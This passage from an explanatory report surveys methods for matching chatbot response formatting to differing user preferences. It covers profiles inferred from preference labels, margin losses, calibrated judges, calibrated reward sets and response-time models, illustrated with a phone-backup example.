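A user's earlier preference labels may be easier to use than a history of questions. To test this, Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it label RPR pairs as each user would. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo between 2 and 32 of one user's labelled pairs and asked it to write a profile of that user. The fine-tuned Mistral model used that profile to predict the user's other labels.

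| Predicted user | No profile | From 2 labels | From 8 labels | From 32 labels | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Profile 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Profile 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 labels provided 85% of the benefit of knowing the true profile. Profile 3 gained most because the model's default assumptions were usually wrong for that user. A developer could fairly easily collect 32 comparisons from a regular chatbot user without asking personal questions.

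Real users would probably be harder to learn from. The same language model produced the profiles, labels and responses, and it applied each profile to every pair more consistently than people would. RPR also leaves out superficial criteria, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning a preference for headings or short answers.

A profile also describes what stays the same about a person, but the best format often depends on the task. Someone who usually wants reference documents may urgently need a two-line answer today. The chatbot can't infer that from past choices, but the user can say so in the prompt, or the chatbot can ask.

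Context-conditioned reward models are the most direct method in this section for choosing a format for a particular user, but they need fairly accurate predictions about what the user wants. In the phone example, giving everyone plain text yields an average utility of 0.88. Suppose a model instead predicts whether each user wants a reference document or a quick answer, and gives heavy formatting to the first group and plain text to the second. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it has to be right 77% of the time to do better than plain text for everyone. Heavy formatting has no utility for a user who wants a quick answer, so the model should fall back on plain text when its prediction is uncertain.

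### Matching the split in the votes

Other methods try to reproduce how raters' votes divide, without describing any user. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept a single reward but made the training loss depend on how contested a pair is. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times and used the votes to set a margin m, which is 1 for a 10–0 vote, 0.6 for 8–2 and 0 for 5–5. The loss is

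−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ is now the Bradley-Terry curve, not a standard deviation. Agreed pairs then need a larger gap in scores than contested ones to reach the same loss.

To test the method, three people estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs where the prompt allows several correct answers, a small sample, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose slightly, from 0.572 to 0.626. For a 5–5 pair, the loss is the ordinary one, which still decreases as the model widens the gap in favour of the response the dataset marks as chosen. The method needs no new human labels, but ten answers from one language model may vary for reasons unrelated to users.

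An LLM judge can state the split directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to report the probability that a rater prefers response B. If a dataset has many votes per pair, the judge can learn to state the observed share. With only one vote per pair, the researchers used reinforcement learning with this reward:

1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 65% of raters choose B, a judge that always outputs 65% scores 0.77 on average, one that outputs 50% scores 0.75, and one that outputs 100% scores 0.65. The judge therefore gets the highest average score by outputting the true share of raters who choose B, even though each score uses only one rater's vote.

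With 50,000 votes in total, a judge trained on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts did better than one trained on ten votes for each of 5,000, although the two were also trained by different methods. The better judge, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, was typically off by about 28 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without training. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced its error to 29. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random personas, so the study doesn't show how well the judge would predict a split among people.

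In the phone example, a calibrated judge would predict a 60–40 preference for heavy formatting over plain text. That is more accurate than declaring a winner, but it doesn't identify which users prefer plain text.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted set of rewards. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the rewards that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. In the phone example, a reward that gives higher scores to more formatting could have a weight of 0.6, and one that gives higher scores to less formatting could have a weight of 0.4.

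The method builds the set one reward at a time. The first is fitted to the vote shares, each later one is fitted to the remaining error, and the weights are then adjusted. This requires several votes per pair but no record of who cast them. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four rewards matched the votes better than the best possible single reward that always backs one response completely. This is a weak baseline, because such a reward in effect predicts 100% for a pair that splits 3–1, whereas a single Bradley-Terry reward can predict 75%.

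The rewards in a calibrated set needn't correspond to real groups of people, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. The phone votes would look exactly the same if the raters fell into these four groups:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Heavy, light, plain |
| 20% | Light, heavy, plain |
| 20% | Plain, heavy, light |
| 20% | Plain, light, heavy |

Every pair still splits 60–40 in favour of more formatting, but now a fifth of raters like light formatting best, whereas nobody did before.

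Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward. A chatbot could then show several answers, or use the model that best fits a preference the user has stated. This can give a user the right format, but only if the user states a preference and someone has worked out which model satisfies it. Another option is to pick a model at random according to the weights, which reproduces the variety of people's preferences but doesn't match the model to the user. In the phone example, 60% of the people who want a quick answer would get heavy formatting, and average utility would be 0.71, compared with 0.88 if everyone got plain text.

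### Response times

Votes don't show how strongly a rater prefers an option, but the time the rater takes to choose might. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and decides when the total reaches a threshold, b or −b. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility between the options. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a scaling factor. Larger differences in utility also lead to faster decisions.

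Suppose raters compare heavy formatting with plain text in the phone example, and b is 5. Those who imagine a reference document see a difference of 0.2, so they choose heavy formatting 88% of the time and take 19 units of time on average. Those who imagine a quick answer see a difference of 1, so they nearly always choose plain text and take 5 units on average. Heavy formatting wins the vote by 53 to 47, but the faster decisions for plain text indicate a stronger preference.

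Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted average of the votes equal the average difference in utility. They also show how to estimate b from the times. With enough data, their method would find that plain text is better by 0.28 points on average, even if every rater were anonymous and judged only one pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always recover average utility, but that proof doesn't apply here because the method also uses response times.

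Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an existing experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On 5,000 of those choices, their estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the participants' individual preferences, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from votes alone already scored between 0.993 and 0.994, leaving little room for improvement. They have not tested the method on preference labels for language models, and standard datasets of those labels don't record response times.

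Raters comparing two chatbot responses probably spend most of their time reading, unlike people choosing between two sums of money. A rater may take minutes to read a long answer and then decide instantly. The method can allow for time spent on things other than deciding, but that time varies with the length of the text and the rater's reading speed. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is doubtful when some skim and others check every fact.

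If these problems turn out to be manageable, response times could correct the ranking of formats for the average user at almost no cost, but a chatbot couldn't use them to predict which format the person asking it about phone backups would prefer.
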